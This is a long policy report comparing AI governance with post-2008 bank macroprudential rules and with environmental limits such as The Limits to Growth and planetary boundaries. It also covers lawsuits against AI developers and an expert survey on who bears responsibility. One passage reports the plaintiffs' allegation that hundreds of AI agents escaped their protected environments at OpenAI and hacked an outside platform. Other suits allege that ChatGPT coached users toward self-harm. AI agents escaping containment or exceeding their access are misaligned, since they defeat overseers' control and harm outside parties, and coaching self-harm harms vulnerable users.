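A court can apply existing law when a legislature has passed nothing new. It can award damages, impose penalties or issue an injunction (an order to do or stop doing something). But it has to wait for somebody to bring a case, and it can only bind the parties to that case.

The cases about harm from chatbots are closest to courts' ordinary work. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that it misrepresented ChatGPT's safety. The state says the chatbot gave information to school shooters, offered guidance on self-harm and addicted young users. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that in September Florida asked for an order to stop OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors. The motion was still pending in mid-November.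 Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

In both cases the states ask for much more than a remedy for the harm they describe. A judge might well find that ChatGPT endangered teenagers and still see no reason to supervise OpenAI's research. The ordinary part of the claims could still affect structural risk, because heavy penalties would make careless releases more expensive and developers outside the case would notice. OpenAI's spokesperson objected that policy should apply to the whole industry, "not just one company". The objection is self-interested, but an order against OpenAI alone would give its rivals an advantage.

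A suit filed on 12 November 2026 targets several rival AI developers at once. In *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits (Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. They ask for one order to stop the defendants from developing or deploying systems more capable than their best ones on the day of filing, and another to stop them from letting AI autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems.

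The plaintiffs point to incidents such as one in July 2026, when they say hundreds of AI agents escaped their protected environments at OpenAI and hacked an outside platform, and the company took days to find out. They also quote warnings from the companies' own leaders, and argue that competition pushes the firms towards ever more capable AI. The last argument is a structural diagnosis, and the proposed remedy fits it fairly well, because if all five stopped together, none would lose ground to the other four. They could still lose ground to developers in China and to American companies outside the suit. The judge would also have to decide what counts as "more capable". A new model might be better at mathematics but worse at following instructions, or equally able but far cheaper to run in large numbers.

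As private plaintiffs, the nonprofits suing the AI companies can use California's unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that they claim to have diverted resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from AI. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this part may succeed. The nonprofits will probably find it harder to show that building a more capable model is itself an unlawful practice or a public nuisance. An executive's estimate that AI might go very badly is evidence of what that executive believes, but it is far from proof that a company has broken the law.

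As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny. A state judge may be reluctant to use a consumer-protection statute to set the pace of a worldwide technology. But if the suit survives early attempts to dismiss it, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents, which might help regulators and legislators whatever the verdict.

### Whom experts hold responsible

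*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey of 272 experts published in June 2026, compared these groups systematically. It was a Delphi study, in which experts give ratings anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The researchers ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. The survey covered 24 risks, from privacy loss to AI-enabled weapons. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one.

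For each risk, the experts scored seven kinds of actor from 1 to 5 on vulnerability and on responsibility. The researchers defined responsibility by combining three things:

- obligation, or how far an actor should lead efforts against the risk
- capability, or whether it has the skills and resources to do so
- causal influence, or how much it contributes to the harm.

Developers of general-purpose models received median responsibility scores of 4 or 5 across nearly all the risks. So did "governance actors", a category that includes governments, regulators and standards bodies. Users and the wider public were rated the most vulnerable, but mostly scored only 2 or 3 for responsibility. One expert argued that the public lacks the leverage to reduce the risks, and that blaming it would misplace accountability.

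These scores do not show who has the power to act. A 5 could mean that a developer is able to fix a problem, or that it caused the problem and should pay for it, and the survey did not measure these three things separately. The companies that supply computing power and data scored comparatively low, but they may have more power than their scores suggest because every frontier developer depends on them. The researchers also say that disagreement about responsibility was largely about values. If so, more data will not settle it.

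The experts estimated the chance that each risk would lead to catastrophe by 2030, meaning more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to things like democracy. They gave one estimate for business as usual and another for a world in which governments and organizations make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. The estimates for two structural risks changed differently between these scenarios.

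| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics (racing between developers or states) | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% | 39% |

The researchers warn against concluding from these falls that racing is the more tractable problem, because the study's design cannot separate three possible reasons why some risks fell further than others. The experts may have found those risks easier to reduce, measures against them may already have been under way, or the risks may have started higher and so had further to fall.

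A higher starting point cannot explain the difference between these two risks, since power centralization started slightly higher than competitive dynamics and fell less. But the researchers deliberately kept the description of the better world short, so one expert may have imagined strict licensing and another a few voluntary codes. The groups that rated the two risks only partly overlapped, and the margins of error are wide, at roughly 12 to 22 percent for competitive dynamics under business as usual and 12 to 25 percent for power centralization. Most importantly, the survey didn't include how much anyone would spend, and nobody can work out tractability without that figure.

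The experts' comments suggest why power centralization might persist. One expert wrote that the companies developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, which makes centralization hard to reverse by technical means alone. If so, the actors with the most responsibility for this risk also profit from it.

### Responsibility without incentive

The survey concludes that the actors whom experts hold most responsible have structural reasons not to act. For example, a developer that spends heavily to protect its models from theft pays the cost itself, while most of the benefit goes to the public. It also raises the concern that developers under competitive pressure will lobby for weaker rules, so that companies and governments both weaken when each should be making up for the other's failures.

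OpenAI's pause is some evidence against the strongest version of this claim. Swenson notes that several chief executives have also spoken in favour of slowing development. But an executive who wants everyone to slow down may still refuse to slow down alone.

Outside AI, too, the people who bear a risk are often not the ones who must prevent it. Airline passengers cannot inspect an engine, and patients cannot test a drug. In those industries, manufacturers have reasons to be careful because of mandatory standards, enforcement, liability and the public's low tolerance for accidents. The same pressures exist for AI in an early form. Some of the EU's standards are late, and the American lawsuits have hardly begun.

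The survey's researchers suggest regulation, liability, mandatory insurance and transparency rules as ways to shift the cost back to developers. Liability deters less as the possible harm grows, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and so has little financial reason to prevent damage beyond that. Insurance could raise that limit, but perhaps not far enough. The plaintiffs in the November suit cite a warning, in a filing for Anthropic's share sale, that the entire insurance industry may be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. A regulator with the power to refuse a release would probably do more to prevent harms of that size than a claim for damages afterwards, but in most countries a legislature would first have to create that power.

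## Bank regulation after 2008: how systemic risk became a set of tools

Long before the financial crisis of 2007–9, bank supervisors could refuse a bank a licence, inspect its books and decide how much capital it needed. Capital is money from a bank's shareholders and from profits it has kept, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. But supervisors used these powers mainly to keep each bank sound, and the crisis showed that this was not enough to keep the whole system sound. Over the next few years, governments and central banks built up macroprudential regulation, meaning financial rules aimed at the stability of the whole system. Few analyses of structural risk have led to so many usable tools, although people still disagree about how well these tools work.

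### From an obscure term to new authorities

The word "macroprudential" goes back to the 1970s, when the Bank of England used it in a paper for the forerunner of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where national regulators agree common rules for banks. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, reports in *Moving forward with macroprudential frameworks* (2018) that the term remained mostly obscure until 2000. That year Andrew Crockett, then general manager of the BIS, called for a macroprudential approach in a speech. He distinguished the stability of the financial system from that of individual institutions. Supervisors could often use the same instruments for both, but for different reasons and with different settings.

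When house prices fall and a bank loses money on its mortgages, its supervisor will want it to lend less and perhaps sell some assets, so that it has enough capital left. This is sensible for one bank, but if every bank does it, asset prices fall further, businesses cannot borrow, and all the banks lose more. In a boom, rising prices make borrowers look safer, so banks lend more, which pushes prices up again. Economists call this amplification procyclicality. It can happen without any bank breaking a rule or misjudging its own position, so the risk has the same form as those Zwetsloot and Dafoe later described for AI.

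Crockett's speech did not prevent the crisis, and stress tests, which estimate how banks would fare in a severe downturn, gave little warning of it. Afterwards the institutions changed quickly. In November 2010 the G20 leaders asked the BIS, the International Monetary Fund and the Financial Stability Board to do more work on macroprudential policy. A month later the Basel Committee published Basel III, an agreement on bank capital and liquidity that each country puts into its own law.

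The United States created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010. The Treasury secretary chairs it, the heads of the main federal financial regulators sit on it, and it can place a large non-bank firm under the supervision of the Federal Reserve. The European Union then created the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which can issue warnings and recommendations but not orders. Britain had divided responsibility for financial stability between the Treasury, the Bank of England and a separate supervisor. It later gave most of that responsibility to the Bank of England, which now has a Financial Policy Committee to carry it out.

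Some of these authorities have much more power than others, and a government can make a body responsible for systemic risk without giving it the power to act. The BIS found that many of the committees set up after the crisis could not make binding decisions. Only six of the 14 emerging-market central banks on such committees said the committees had helped to coordinate policy.

### How the diagnosis became a decision

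The claim that the financial system amplifies booms and busts is too general for a supervisor to act on. Regulators turned it into a decision in four steps.

1. They chose intermediate objectives, because financial stability itself is hard to define. The three international bodies settled on building up buffers that banks can use in bad times, restraining booms, and reducing the weaknesses that come from links between institutions and from reliance on a few large ones.
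2. They looked for indicators. If the objective is to restrain a lending boom, somebody has to know when lending is unusually high, so researchers tested which statistics had risen before past banking crises.
3. They matched instruments to the objectives. Almost every instrument that supervisors already had, such as capital requirements and limits on risky loans, could serve the new purpose if they set it with the whole system in mind.
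4. They gave the decision to an authority. In Britain, for example, the Financial Policy Committee decides how much extra capital banks need because of the state of the credit cycle.

ESRB (2014), a recommendation to EU countries on the countercyclical capital buffer, follows the same steps. It begins with the amplification of shocks, concludes that banks need additional capital when system-wide risk is growing, and then cites the Basel guidance and the EU directive that turned this conclusion into law.

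### The countercyclical capital buffer

The countercyclical capital buffer is extra capital that banks build up when credit is growing too fast and can use when the boom ends. Regulators set it as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, which count a bank's loans according to their risk. A £100 loan with a risk weight of 50 percent counts as £50. A bank that falls short of the buffer can keep operating but must limit its dividends and bonuses.

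The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) includes a formula for its size. An authority first adds up what households and non-financial businesses owe and divides the total by GDP. It then subtracts the long-term trend of that ratio. If private debt is 166 percent of GDP and the trend is 160 percent, the gap is 6 percentage points. Between a gap of 2 points and a gap of 10, the buffer rises in a straight line:

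Buffer (%) = 2.5 × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

A 6-point gap therefore gives 1.25 percent. The last column of the table shows what this means for a bank with £200 billion of risk-weighted assets, all in the country concerned.

| Credit gap, in points | Buffer | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | 0% | £0 |
| 4 | 0.625% | £1.25 billion |
| 6 | 1.25% | £2.5 billion |
| 8 | 1.875% | £3.75 billion |
| 10 or more | 2.5% | £5 billion |

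Researchers at the BIS had compared this credit gap with several other indicators. House and share prices also rose before crises, but they began falling so early that a buffer tied to them would have shrunk before the trouble started. Bank profits worked well in some countries but badly in others. Loan losses were a poor guide because they are about as low in a mild upswing as in an extreme one. The credit gap did best, especially when it included loans from outside the banking system. Including those loans helps because banks can suffer from a credit boom that other lenders caused. It also gives banks less reason to move their lending elsewhere.

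The trend comes from a standard statistical filter, set to keep it very smooth because credit cycles last much longer than ordinary business cycles. A long boom pulls the trend up, so normal lending looks low for years afterwards. One EU official said that in some countries the gap stood at minus 25 points and would take fifty years to close. A country in that position could have another boom before the formula required any buffer.

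The Basel Committee knew that the formula would sometimes be misleading, for example when the gap widened only because GDP had fallen, and told authorities to treat it as a starting point. They can also consider asset prices, surveys of lending conditions and other information they find useful, provided they explain their decisions. ECB (2019), a note from the European Central Bank, calls this "guided discretion". Banks get up to 12 months' notice of an increase in the buffer, while a cut takes effect immediately.

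If Sweden raised the buffer for Swedish banks alone, German banks could undercut them by offering Swedish borrowers cheaper loans. Basel III deals with this collective-action problem by making the buffer depend on where the borrowers are. The Swedish authority sets the buffer for lending in Sweden, and the German authority makes German banks apply it to their loans there. A bank with three-quarters of its lending in a country with a 1.25 percent buffer, and the rest in a country with none, needs a buffer of about 0.94 percent overall. This arrangement helps the buffer meet most of the six criteria for a lever. But the agreement covers only banks, so a pension fund or private credit fund can lend in Sweden without holding the buffer.

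The buffer's main purpose is to let banks absorb losses without cutting off credit. The Basel Committee described slower lending during the boom as a side benefit. Britain has put still more emphasis on absorbing losses by keeping a "neutral" buffer of 2 percent in ordinary times. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2025) reports that the buffer stayed there in December 2025, when household and company debt was low. Under the Basel formula, a 2 percent buffer would require credit to be 8.4 points above trend. With the neutral buffer, banks already have the capital when something goes wrong, so spotting a boom in time matters less.

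### Surcharges and loan caps

Other tools depend less on judging the state of the credit cycle. The Basel Committee scores the world's largest banks on their size, complexity, cross-border business and links to other institutions, and on how hard it would be to replace their services. Banks with high scores must hold extra capital equal to between 1 and 3.5 percent of their risk-weighted assets. The surcharge makes their failure less likely and gives them some reason not to grow.

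Loan-to-value caps limit how much a buyer can borrow against a home. Under an 80 percent cap, a bank can lend at most £240,000 on a £300,000 house, so the price can fall by a fifth before the borrower owes more than the house is worth. A cap also reduces the number of people who can buy, which may slow the rise in house prices. The people it shuts out are often those with the least savings, and they notice immediately, so caps are more politically awkward than capital requirements, which most voters have never heard of.

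Authorities can also target a particular kind of loan. Brazil restricted only the car loans its central bank considered especially risky. The Basel rules now include a sectoral version of the countercyclical buffer that can apply, for example, only to home loans. A narrow measure does less harm to the rest of the economy, but lenders can avoid it more easily.

### What the tools have done

Regulators have used these tools often enough for researchers to study the results. BIS counted 845 macroprudential measures in 55 economies between 1995 and 2018. The evidence is strongest that the measures make banks more resilient, since a higher capital requirement leaves banks with more capital almost by definition. A few studies suggest that the measures have also reduced the risks banks run. The main doubt is whether banks can use the capital when they need it.

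The evidence on lending booms is more mixed. Across many countries, tighter loan-to-value caps and limits on repayments relative to income seem to slow the growth of housing credit, and the repayment limits also seem to slow house price growth. Other measures had little visible effect, and some appeared to have the opposite of the intended effect. Such studies may understate the effects, since authorities tend to tighten the rules when credit is already growing fast. Even so, the BIS concluded that the measures had not always prevented dangerous booms. Relaxing loan-to-value and repayment limits appeared to have no effect on lending in a downturn, perhaps because people do not want to borrow then.

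When regulators restrict lending, some of it shifts to forms the rules don't cover. When Malaysia tightened its limits on mortgages to individuals, people avoided the limits by setting up companies to buy homes. Elsewhere, restrictions on banks seem to have led non-banks to lend more, and limits on banks' foreign borrowing seem to have led companies to sell more bonds abroad. After Switzerland imposed a countercyclical buffer on mortgages, lending to businesses rose. The rise in business lending may be harmless, but the Malaysian buyers took the same risks as before through their companies.

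The COVID-19 pandemic was the first big test of releasing the buffer. In March 2020 the Bank of England cut its buffer from 1 percent to zero and cancelled a planned rise to 2 percent. Sweden cut its own from 2.5 percent to zero. Banks in most countries stayed solvent and kept lending, and the cuts did not cause the panic some officials had feared, probably because everyone already knew about the pandemic. But governments guaranteed many of the loans and central banks supplied cheap funding, so it is hard to know how much the cuts achieved. Many countries, including the United States, had no buffer to cut. Many banks also seemed reluctant to draw on other buffers that regulators said they could use, for fear of limits on dividends and a bad reaction from investors.

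British banks faced a smaller test in 2026, when war in the Middle East drove up energy prices and interest rates. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found no sign that banks were restricting loans to protect their capital. By the third quarter, new lending to households and businesses was 9 percent higher than a year earlier, according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026). This fits the claim that more capital makes banks steadier but does not prove it, since nobody can observe how the same banks would have behaved with less.

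### Why supervisors got tools without instructions

Basel III specifies how to calculate a credit gap but leaves authorities to decide how to respond, and they have strong reasons to do nothing. Tightening the rules makes loans harder to get while the economy seems healthy, and that effect is visible at once. Nobody thanks the authorities for a crisis that doesn't happen, and if the danger proves imaginary, they have raised a false alarm. BIS calls the result a bias towards inaction. Its data show that authorities tighten more often as the credit gap grows, but they tend to wait for clearer signs of trouble even though acting early usually works better.

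An automatic rule would have protected them from some of this pressure, and officials knew it. The committee of European bank supervisors said that countercyclical policy should rest on automatic rules. *The open-endedness of macroprudential policy* (2019) draws on policy documents and confidential interviews with senior officials and people from the banking industry. It argues that the final rules left so much open mainly because of the nature of systemic risk. This risk is endogenous, which means that the financial system itself produces it. Prices depend on what investors believe about other investors, financial products keep changing, and a small disturbance can suddenly become a large one.

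This makes the risk hard to measure. Market prices reflect the same optimism that is causing the problem, so a system often looks safest when it is most fragile. Indicators based on history avoid some of that optimism, but they work only if the next crisis resembles earlier ones. The ESRB was supposed to develop a colour-coded warning system for the public and began designing "heat maps" of where danger was building up, but then decided to keep them for internal use. An official explained that many indicators had turned green just when the staff were most worried. In Britain, the Financial Policy Committee listed eighteen core indicators for the countercyclical buffer without saying what combination would make it act.

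Responding to systemic risk is also difficult. If regulators commit to a published rule, banks will adapt to it, and an indicator that used to predict crises may stop doing so. If regulators use their judgement instead, a sudden move may frighten markets, because investors will assume that the authorities have information they lack. For example, releasing a buffer could look like an official announcement that a crisis has begun.

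Banks' internal risk models pose another version of this dilemma. A model based on current conditions shows little risk in a boom and a great deal in a slump, which makes both more extreme. A model that averages over the cycle is steadier but may miss real deterioration. Regulators could prescribe a single model, but then all banks would make the same mistakes, like the lenders in the earlier example who all bought one credit model. Regulators settled on a mixture of these approaches and left banks considerable freedom.

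Other scholars had attributed the limited reforms to bank lobbying, institutional inertia, the survival of pre-crisis ideas and the difficulty of getting countries to agree. According to *The open-endedness of macroprudential policy*, these explanations assume that a workable solution existed and somebody blocked it. The officials' accounts count against that assumption, particularly since many officials had wanted firm rules at the start. But regulators are not neutral witnesses, since an official who lost a political fight may prefer to remember the problem as technically impossible to solve.

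The argument is a good explanation for why nobody wrote down exactly when to raise the buffer. It explains much less about the level of permanent requirements, because a fixed surcharge or loan cap does not require anyone to detect a boom. Lobbying is a more natural explanation for that level. The two explanations can also reinforce each other, since a rule that leaves the timing to judgement gives banks another chance to argue for delay at every decision.

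*The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* defends the credit gap. It accepts many of the criticisms but argues that some critics misunderstand the indicator's purpose. Across many countries and crises, the gap has been a robust single indicator of growing financial weakness. That record is enough to justify using it as a starting point for discussion, which is all the Basel Committee intended, but not as an automatic rule.

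### The recent loosening in Britain

In December 2025 the Bank of England lowered its benchmark for the banking system's capital needs from about 14 to about 13 percent of risk-weighted assets. The Standard's *Bank of England sees greater financial risks from AI and lending* describes this as the first cut in capital requirements for British banks since the 2008 crisis. The Bank completed a wider review on 26 November 2026. Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) reports that the new proposals would reduce requirements for the major banks by around half a percentage point in normal times. For a bank with £200 billion of risk-weighted assets, that would mean £1 billion less in required capital.

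Banks had been asking for relief. City AM's *Bank of England warns of rising global threat* cites a claim by their trade body, UK Finance, that the rules had led the industry to build up as much as £54 billion of extra capital. The Bank of England also had its own reasons for granting relief, including stress tests in which the largest lenders survived a severe shock and kept lending. Those results are only partly reassuring, because banks also did well in the tests before 2008, and BIS notes that such tests do not capture well what happens when many institutions sell assets at once.

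Some of the changes may improve the system. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises individual banks, will consider lowering minimum requirements for domestic lending to offset the neutral buffer of 2 percent. Capital in the buffer is more useful in a downturn than the same amount in the minimum, because regulators can release a buffer in a crisis, whereas a bank that falls below its minimum is in serious trouble. The Bank hopes eventually to have a single releasable buffer, which would also address banks' reluctance to use their buffers in 2020.

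The timing is harder to defend. Countercyclical policy should tighten as risks build up, but the Bank announced the cut in the same report in which it warned that several dangers could strike at once. It can reply that debt in Britain is low and that the new dangers come mostly from abroad. It also says that reducing requirements much further would risk instability. But the bias towards inaction would produce similar pressure for looser rules eighteen years after a crisis, when the cost of capital is still obvious and fewer people remember what the capital is for.

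### AI borrowing as a diagnosis in search of a tool

One of those dangers is the borrowing that pays for AI data centres. The November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that it makes stress more likely to spread between parts of the financial system. The Bank expects the largest technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice the 2025 amount. That would be about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

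The financing is circular when, for example, a chip company invests in an AI developer that uses the money to buy the chip company's products. This makes both companies look healthier, but both suffer if demand for AI disappoints. Some of the debt also sits in separate entities outside the technology companies' accounts, which makes it hard for a lender to work out who will bear a loss. Much of the debt runs for more than ten years, but a data centre may become outdated sooner if it cannot support the latest chips.

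In July the Bank of England described a scenario in which investors lose faith in AI profits and American share prices fall by 45 percent over six quarters. British GDP falls by 2.2 percentage points. The damage stays within the range of stress tests that British banks had already passed. But the Bank assumed that government bond markets would keep working well, and acknowledged that the consequences could be worse if they did not.

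So far the Bank has mostly responded by monitoring how quickly companies build AI infrastructure, who finances it, what the technology can do and how fast businesses adopt it. It also wants financial firms to understand their exposures better. Warnings alone occasionally change behaviour. Chilean banks seem to have shifted towards safer mortgages after their central bank raised concerns in 2012, but the BIS found few such cases.

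The countercyclical buffer does not suit the problem well. The guide used to set it tracks what British households and businesses owe, while much of the new debt is dollar bonds that American companies sell to investors worldwide. The Financial Policy Committee has no authority over how Meta or Oracle pays for a data centre. It could seek higher capital requirements for British banks' loans to such projects, but private credit funds would probably take over some of the lending, as non-banks have done elsewhere.

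A smaller step looks more practical. The Prudential Regulation Authority could require banks and insurers to report their direct and indirect exposure to AI companies in a common format by a fixed date. This would not reduce the borrowing, but it would replace general advice to understand exposures with a duty that a supervisor can check. It would also provide some of the data that any stronger measure would need.

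### Why conversion was possible here

After 2008, regulators had several advantages that people worried about AI mostly lack. Every major economy already had bank supervisors with trained staff and the legal power to give banks orders. Regulators already used capital requirements, so they could create the countercyclical buffer by adding a new formula to a familiar tool. International negotiators had been meeting in Basel since the 1970s and could adapt existing rules instead of writing a new treaty.

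The Basel Committee could also test its formula on credit and GDP figures from 24 countries, which covered enough banking crises to compare indicators. The test was imperfect, but it gave negotiators specific results to argue about. Nobody can yet run such a test for an AI race or gradual disempowerment, because there is no set of past cases with known outcomes.

The crisis then created the political will to act. Crockett had diagnosed the problem seven years earlier, but the idea had little effect at first. Because of his work, officials had a concept ready when governments suddenly wanted one, which supports Dafoe's view that early research can prove useful later. By then, though, the losses had happened. AI researchers can draft powers and collect measurements in advance, but they cannot count on a first crisis that is bad enough to move legislators and mild enough to recover from.

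## The Limits to Growth, planetary boundaries and the ozone layer

Bank supervisors got most of their new tools only after the losses, but environmental scientists have tried several times to warn governments before the worst of the harm, with very different results. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) warned that continued economic growth would probably end in collapse. The book sold millions of copies, but no major government set out to stop its economy growing. In 2009, another group of scientists proposed the planetary boundaries, which have given countries and companies numerical targets, though hardly any of them are required to meet these. The warning about the ozone layer led to a treaty that has ended almost all production of the chemicals that damage it.

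### How World3 produces a collapse

The Club of Rome, an informal group of about seventy scientists, industrialists and others, commissioned the 1972 study from a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The team's computer model, World3, tracks five stocks, or quantities that build up or run down over time: population, capital, food, non-renewable resources and pollution. About a hundred causal links connect them.

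Two feedback loops drive growth. More people have more children, who later have children of their own. More factories produce more output, some of which goes into building more factories. Other loops hold growth back. If population rises faster than food production, each person has less to eat and the death rate goes up. As mines run down, extracting each tonne takes more capital, which leaves less for everything else.

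Delays make these limits harder to respect. Meadows and colleagues calculated what would happen if the world phased out the pesticide DDT between 1970 and 2000. The amount of DDT in fish would keep rising for more than ten years and not return to its 1970 level until 1995. A society that waits for visible harm before acting will therefore see that harm get worse before it improves.

For the "standard run", the modellers assumed no great change in people's values or in how the world economy worked. Resources in 1970 are still at about 95 percent of their 1900 level, but then they fall quickly. Industry puts more and more capital into obtaining them, until new investment no longer covers the wear on existing factories. Industrial output collapses, and so does farming, because farms depend on fertiliser, pesticides and fuel. Population keeps rising for a while, then falls for lack of food and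 health care. When the resources in the model are doubled, industry grows for longer but still collapses, this time because of pollution.

### What the report asked for, and of whom

Meadows and colleagues found a package of changes that avoided the collapse in their model. Births would equal deaths from 1975, and from 1990 investment would only replace worn-out capital. Each unit of industrial output would use a quarter as many resources and cause a quarter as much pollution. Average income would settle at about $1,800 a head, three times the world average at the time but about half the American one. If the world waited until 2000 to adopt a gentler version of the package, it would use as many resources during the 25-year delay as it would otherwise have used in 125 years.

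These were goals for the whole world, and World3 contained no countries or governments that could pursue them. Meadows and colleagues admitted they could say "very little" about practical steps. In a commentary at the end of the book, the Club of Rome's executive committee gave the main responsibility to rich countries, which were to slow the growth of their own material output while helping poorer ones to grow. But the committee thought serious discussion of where to start would be possible only after a large body of opinion in many countries had accepted the message.

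The book does mention a few ideas that are much closer to levers. One would require every user of a river to place its intake pipe downstream of its own waste pipe. A national legislature could pass that law, and a factory that polluted the water would be the first harmed by it.

At least one powerful official took up the larger message. In February 1972 Sicco Mansholt, the European commissioner for agriculture, wrote to the president of the European Commission to propose a new economic policy based on the MIT work. According to a summary of the letter by Het Nieuwe Instituut, a Dutch museum, Mansholt doubted that the Commission could make concrete proposals to the member states. Martinez-Alier (2014) recounts that Mansholt favoured zero growth and then led the Commission for ten months. But Alexander King, one of the leaders of the Club, which had sponsored the work, wrote to the Commission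 to dispute Mansholt's reading, because the Club did not want zero growth.

China's response was much more forceful. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh has traced part of the reasoning behind the one-child policy to Song Jian, a missile scientist who had met European researchers working on population models in the Club of Rome's tradition. Other historians give more weight to the Communist Party's existing birth-planning campaigns. Meadows and colleagues had described their rule that births must equal deaths as an experimental device, not necessarily a political recommendation. A government with enough power can still treat such a device as an instruction, and China's enforcement of the policy included forced abortions and sterilisations.

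### Nordhaus's criticism and the comparisons with data

The economist William Nordhaus attacked this kind of modelling in 1973 in a critique of *World Dynamics*, a book by Jay Forrester, who had built the prototype for World3. Nordhaus complained that Forrester had drawn none of the model's relationships or variables from actual data. Resilience's *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (2018), by Ugo Bardi, a defender of the 1972 report, gives Forrester's reply that Nordhaus had taken one equation about birth rates, held everything else constant, and compared it with historical figures in which everything else had changed. That is a good answer on birth rates, but it does not remove the wider worry that the modellers had guessed many of the relationships, as Meadows and colleagues openly did for the effect of pollution on life expectancy.

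Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, made a stronger argument, which concerns technical progress. In a simple model of growth, two things drag living standards down: a growing population has to share a fixed amount of land and limited resources, and the resources themselves run out. To offset both, technology has to improve by at least

(share of land and resources in production × population growth) + (share of resources × depletion rate)

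With Nordhaus's figures, this drag is 0.2 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.5%, or 0.25 percent a year. Productivity in developed countries had historically improved by 1 to 2 percent a year. World3 left out continuing technical progress, so its economy could not offset the drag.

Nordhaus's optimistic result depends on its own assumptions, particularly that producers can easily substitute labour and capital for scarce resources. If they cannot, and technology does not reduce the need for the scarce resource, growth ends in his model too. Nordhaus accepted this and concluded that only evidence about the real economy could settle the dispute.

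Several researchers have since compared World3 with that evidence. Graham Turner found in 2008 and again in 2012 that history had followed the standard run most closely. In *The Limits to Growth model*, Herrington (2022) used a later version of World3 and compared data on ten variables, including population, food and pollution, with four scenarios.

| Scenario | Main assumption | What happens | Fit with the data |
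|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Historical trends continue | Collapse as resources run out | In between |
| Business as usual 2 | Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | Joint closest |
| Comprehensive technology | Exceptionally fast innovation | Some decline, no collapse | Joint closest |
| Stabilised world | New technology and new priorities | No collapse, high welfare | Furthest |

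Herrington, who sits on a Club of Rome commission, regards the close fit as evidence of the model's accuracy. But the two best-fitting scenarios only begin to diverge after 2020, and one of them avoids collapse. The data up to then are therefore evidence that the model describes growth reasonably well, but provide almost no evidence about whether a collapse follows.

Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, went further and adjusted the model to fit fifty years of data. They varied 35 of its parameters one at a time and kept the changes that brought the results closer to the data, which cut the average error by 18 percent. The new version still shows a collapse, between 2024 and 2030, because resources run out. They warn against relying on the timing, since resources and pollution are the hardest parts of the model to compare with data.

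There are other reasons for caution. One of the fitted values puts 102 percent of the working-age population in the labour force, which suggests that the procedure sometimes matched the curves by using values that make no sense. Food was the worst-fitting of the eight variables, and the recalibration made its fit slightly worse. In the baseline of the earlier 1992 update, as Nordhaus reports it, food production per person peaks in 1994 and then falls by 40 percent over three decades. The world's food supply per person has grown since then.

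### Why so few governments acted

Inaccuracy explains only part of the report's failure, since governments regularly act on uncertain economic forecasts. Critics did raise serious doubts early on. In *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, published by the research organisation RAND, Allen (1975) found that Forrester and Meadows had overstated the case for their model.

A bigger problem was that no authority can set the world's birth rate or its stock of capital. But the Club of Rome's members could reach people who controlled budgets, taxes and environmental laws in most of the rich world. Schmelzer (2017) shows that the Club began within the OECD, the organisation of industrialised countries, where King was scientific director.

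The cost was probably the main obstacle. A country that stopped growing alone would have borne the whole cost while its neighbours went on using up resources, so the proposal failed the test of whether an actor can bear the cost if others do not follow. Even if every country had followed, sharing the model's stable income equally would have halved the average American's income. Governments want to be very sure a problem is real before they accept a cost that large, and Nordhaus had given them good reasons to doubt the analysis.

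### Planetary boundaries and the problem of shares

Nordhaus also showed how a physical limit could apply even with good technology. In his example, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which would add about 600 billion tonnes of carbon, would be catastrophic. If natural processes remove 1/120 of the excess each year, they would take out 5 billion tonnes a year at that threshold. About two-thirds of emissions stay in the air at first, so the world could emit 7.5 billion tonnes a year without ever reaching the threshold. Emissions in 1992 were about 6 billion tonnes. Nordhaus stressed that nobody had shown these assumptions to be realistic, but fossil fuels alone now release more than 10 billion tonnes a year.

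In 2009 a group led by the Swedish scientist Johan Rockström applied similar reasoning to nine processes that keep the planet stable, including the climate, fresh water, land use and the nitrogen cycle. For each process they:

1. chose something to measure, such as the concentration of carbon dioxide
2. compared it with conditions over roughly the last 12,000 years, when the climate was unusually steady
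3. estimated the range in which the danger becomes serious
4. put the boundary at the safe end of that range.

The range for carbon dioxide is 350 to 450 parts per million, so the boundary is 350. The air held about 280 parts per million before industrialisation and holds about 425 now. Crossing a boundary means that we have entered a zone of rising risk, not that a collapse has begun.

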